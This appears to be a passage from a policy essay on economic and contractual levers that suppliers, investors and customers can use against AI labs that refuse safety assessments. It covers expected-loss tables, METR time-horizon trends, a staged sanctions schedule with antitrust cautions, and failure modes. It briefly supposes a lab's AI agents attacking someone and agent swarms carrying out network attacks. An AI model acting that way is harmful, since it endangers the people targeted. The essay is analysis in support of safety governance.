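| Rich company | Researchers refuse to work there | 20% | $3,000m | 50% | 6 months | $225m |
| Rich company | Business customers leave | 40% | $1,000m | 60% | 12 months | $120m |
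| Rich company | Chip makers stop selling | 2% | $20,000m | 50% | 12 months | $100m |
| Rich company | App stores remove its app | 5% | $4,000m | 40% | None | $80m |
| Start-up | Cloud company suspends it | 30% | $2,000m | 50% | 6 months | $225m |
| Start-up | Investors refuse new money | 40% | $1,000m | 50% | 6 months | $150m |
| Start-up | Business customers leave | 40% | $200m | 60% | 12 months | $24m |
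| Open-weight lab | Rivals block access to their models | 90% | $100m | 20% | None | $18m |
| Open-weight lab | Data centres abroad turn it away | 10% | $500m | 30% | 6 months | $11m |
| Open-weight lab | Foreign customers leave | 30% | $50m | 80% | 12 months | $6m |

The first row, for example, is 0.2 × $3,000 million × 0.5 × 0.75 = $225 million.

The rich company expects to lose $525 million, about a quarter of what it gains, so it keeps holding out. A chip maker could change that, but only if the company thought the chip maker was about 32% likely to refuse to supply it, instead of 2%. Reducing the gain would be more practical. If assessors worked faster and delayed the company's models by one week instead of four, holding out would gain it only about $500 million, and the same levers would be just enough to outweigh that. Compliant developers can help speed up assessments by sharing tests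 and training more assessors, which also carries much less legal risk than approaching Nvidia.

The start-up would gain $300 million by refusing but expects to lose $399 million, so it complies. Nearly all of the pressure comes from its cloud supplier and its investors, so it would make sense for developers to concentrate on them.

The open-weight lab expects to lose $35 million, and would lose only about $153 million even if all three groups were certain to act. Its home government might also cover the loss or forbid the lab to comply. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, so offering free safety testing before release would probably work better than a threat.

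The share that a lab can't replace is the least reliable of the four terms, because lever holders know little about the lab's alternatives and the lab has a strong incentive to improve them. The next table shows the results with that share halved for every lever, and then with the lab unable to replace anything.

| Holdout | Gain from refusing | Expected loss with half the share | Expected loss as above | Expected loss if it can replace nothing |
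|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company | $2,000m | $263m | $525m | $1,050m |
| Start-up | $300m | $200m | $399m | $790m |
| Open-weight lab | $200m | $18m | $35m | $135m |

Only the start-up changes its mind and agrees to meet the standards. It would still refuse if a second cloud company could replace three quarters of its lost capacity instead of half, with everything else unchanged. The two cloud companies can't safely agree with each other to deny it service, but each can adopt the same published clause for its own reasons.

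Adding up the losses is too simple because they can overlap. A start-up that goes bankrupt without computers can't lose anything more when its investors leave. One refusal can also make the next more likely. If investors became twice as likely to refuse after reading that the cloud company had suspended service, the start-up's expected loss would rise by $150 million, even without any agreement between the investors and the cloud company. And some labs don't base their decisions on expected losses, as Anthropic showed when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

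### What a year's delay means

The model halves the weight of a lever that takes a year, because the lab can profit undisturbed during that time. The lab's AI would also be much more capable by then. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. The best public models had reached about 27 hours.

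After *t* months at this rate, the horizon has grown by a factor of 2^(t ÷ 3.6).

| Time to effect | Growth in the time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | About 270 hours |

So a lever that needs twelve months takes effect after the time horizon has risen roughly tenfold, from a little over three working days to nearly seven working weeks. The rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error would put the yearly rise between about 8 and 13 times. The individual horizons are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could more than double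 or halve them. The trend also may not continue. In January, METR (2026) still described the long-run doubling time as six to seven months, which would give a rise of only three or four times in a year.

A tenfold rise in the horizon doesn't mean ten times the danger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks in its established suite come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are self-contained, with success criteria a computer can check. Breaking into a network is partly work of this kind, so a longer horizon probably means that a swarm of agents could carry out a more complicated attack. But the horizon doesn't measure whether the agents are inclined to attack anyone or whether the lab would catch them, so two labs with the same horizon could pose very different risks.

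It is easy to read too much into time horizons, even as a measure of ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. METR's own update included tasks that need judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism. It compares projections from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

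Other evidence suggests that there is less time than the public horizons imply. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR's time horizons cover public models, while labs have stronger unreleased ones. METR also estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. After seeing that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. If they are right, a lever that takes twelve months could take effect after the period it was meant to influence. Their forecast could easily be off by years, but a lever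 holder doesn't need to believe it to prefer a clause that works in one month to a scheme that takes twelve.

The levers can also help by delaying a holdout that never gives in. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment. But setting a holdout's training back three months has little benefit if its rivals use that time to race ahead.

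### A sequence of steps

Research on sanctions gives some reason to start with a private warning. The New York Times (2022) reported estimates that governments completely achieved 35% of the aims of the sanctions they imposed, and that the overall success rate is higher when researchers also count sanctions that were only threatened. Labs aren't countries, but a lab that gives way in private also avoids embarrassment, and no supplier has to lose a customer. A lab may also be more willing than usual to accept an outside demand when an attack has forced it to pause model training, as Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had done to OpenAI, Axios reported in July.

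A warning also gives the lab time to prepare. Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013), in *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions*, argue that sanctions hurt most at the beginning, before the target has adjusted, which would explain why most successes come in the first two years. Pressure that builds slowly over several years would therefore be weak when it could be most effective. The schedule below, for a lab that signed contracts with a safety clause and then failed an assessment, takes about six months. The dates are illustrative.

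1. Day 0, private notice. The assessor tells the lab which requirement it has failed and what evidence would show that it has corrected the problem. Competing labs should not co-sign the notice, and nobody should tell the lab that other companies have promised to drop it, because such a promise would itself be an agreement to boycott.
2. Days 1 to 30, time to correct. The lab repairs the weakness and the assessor checks the repair, or the lab appeals. If rivals join these talks and the lab offers to postpone a model, they are negotiating a limit on output.
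3. About day 60, published finding. After any appeal, the assessor publishes the failure together with the lab's reply, and advises nobody to stop dealing with the lab. A standards body that obliged its members to shun a failed lab would turn the finding into a group boycott.
4. From day 60, separate decisions. Each cloud company, insurer, customer and lender reads the finding and applies its own contract. This is the most dangerous step legally, because each of them would like to know that it isn't acting alone. An investor or assessor who carried that reassurance between them would be doing what Toys "R" Us did.
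5. Days 60 to 180, escalation. Holders that began by refusing new business move on to the stronger remedies in their contracts, such as suspending training or demanding repayment. They should not agree on dates, or promise one another to take the next step together.
6. At any point, the way back. When the assessor confirms the correction, each holder restores normal terms within the period its contract sets, perhaps seven days. The legal danger here is a vote by rivals on whether to readmit the lab, or a demand for some extra concession that would make it a weaker competitor.

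If the lab's agents are attacking someone, the cloud company shouldn't wait for these steps. Even in less urgent cases, six months is a long time, because at the current rate time horizons would roughly triple between the first step and the last remedy.

The publication step alone may put some pressure on the holdout lab. Amodei says that customers, the media and recruits sometimes make other companies take an interest in a safety practice.

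A holdout lab has to believe from the start that complying will end the penalties. The review *International Economic Sanctions* explains that targets who expect sanctions to last whatever they do have no reason to comply, and put their effort into adapting to the sanctions and evading them. The start-up could easily end up in this position. If its founders believe that investors will stay away even after a clean report, they expect to lose the $150 million from investors whether or not they comply. Complying then avoids only $249 million of losses, less than the $300 million they gain by refusing.

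### Labs that never signed

The sequence works less well on a lab that has promised nothing. The lab has no breach to correct, so the notice becomes an invitation, and the only finding to publish is that the lab has no current report.

One well-known model suggests leaving such labs alone. In Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, each developer either takes precautions, which are costly and slow, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. A developer that skips them loses all its winnings with probability *p_r*, the chance of a disaster. The results fall into three zones:

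- If p_r is below 1 − 1/s, the developers as a group do better when they skip the precautions.
- If p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), developers take precautions without any pressure.
- In between, they would all be better off with precautions, but each does better by skipping them.

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the middle zone runs from a 33% to a 78% chance of disaster. Developers can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, but doing so slows them too. Punishing everyone who skips precautions helps in the middle zone, but in the low-risk zone it suppresses fast development that is useful under the model's assumptions. Nobody can reliably measure the chance of disaster in advance, so Han and colleagues propose punishing only developers that break a promise to be safe. In their simulations, this improves safety in the middle zone and avoids most of the over-punishment.

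This is a good argument for treating a broken promise more severely than an open refusal and for making sure labs don't regret signing, but a weaker one for ignoring refusers. In the model, the reckless developer loses its winnings in a disaster but nobody outside the race is hurt, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. With strangers' lives at stake, the acceptable level would be far lower. Refusing also has consequences in the model, because developers willing to commit skip precautions when they face one that won't, which in real life would mean more racing.

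Cloud companies and customers don't have to settle this question. They can decline to do business with a lab that has no report, whether or not it ever promised one, and offer better terms to a lab that gets one.

### How combined pressure can fail

The lab may find other suppliers. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early showed that many firms in third countries are often willing to trade with the target of sanctions, and that they can earn more when the sanctions are harsher. A cut-off lab would likewise pay a premium for computing, which would attract sellers who had never served it. If the lab keeps to its release schedule after losing a major supplier, it may have found a replacement. A small cloud company that suddenly orders far more chips than its known customers need may be supplying it. Before adding more levers, the holders should ask who is now supplying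 the lab, since further pressure may only raise the price it pays.

The holdout may also retaliate, as SpaceX could against Anthropic. Retaliation is rarely announced and usually looks like a delayed renewal, a new fee or a sudden complaint about an old contract, so a compliant developer should note which of its suppliers have changed their terms since the finding. Lever holders that start asking for indemnities, or that quietly grant the lab repeated extensions, may be under similar pressure. The developer would be prudent to line up a second supplier before publishing any policy that affects the first.

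Over a longer period, pressure can push a lab into building its own supply. Dizaji and van Bergeijk found that lower oil and gas income created incentives for Iran to become more democratic, but the effect was significant for only two years and turned negative after six or seven, as the economy adjusted. A lab would adjust by building a data centre or hiring a chip design team. If the start-up's own data centre let it replace 90% of its rented capacity, its expected loss would fall from $399 million to $219 million, and it would stop complying. The cloud company would also permanently lose its influence. Orders for transformers and power contracts are early signs of this, but they can be ambiguous, since Anthropic is planning data centres even though nobody has cut it off. Precise triggers and a quick way to regain access reduce the danger, because a lab has less reason to spend billions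 protecting itself from a supplier whose behaviour it can predict.

More secrecy is harder to detect, because the main sign of it is information the lab doesn't release. A lab under pressure may disclose fewer incidents, redact more of its assessments, or keep its best models inside the company. If its use of AI agents doubles while its reported incidents fall to zero, it may have fixed the problem, or it may have stopped looking for incidents or stopped reporting them. An assessor inside the company can check the logs to find out. Outsiders can watch for shorter system cards and for safety staff who leave without being replaced. The contracts can discourage concealment by penalising it much more heavily than an incident the lab reports promptly.

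Finally, the standard may become a way to exclude a safe rival. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Leading labs could exclude a rival this way without conspiring. A small competitor with careful practices might fail because quarterly assessments cost $20 million, or because the few qualified assessors are all busy at larger companies. The clearest warning sign is a lab failing even though assessors find nothing wrong with its monitoring or its models. Other signs are a new requirement that appears soon after a rival has met the old ones, and an exemption that fits the companies that wrote the standard.

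A standards body can test whether its standard penalises labs for being small by giving independent assessors anonymised evidence from every lab, including its own members, and asking which labs should pass. If the assessors' answers differ from the official results, the standard needs changing. A supplier that finds such a flaw should restore service to the excluded lab while the body corrects it, because otherwise it would keep punishing the lab for its size.
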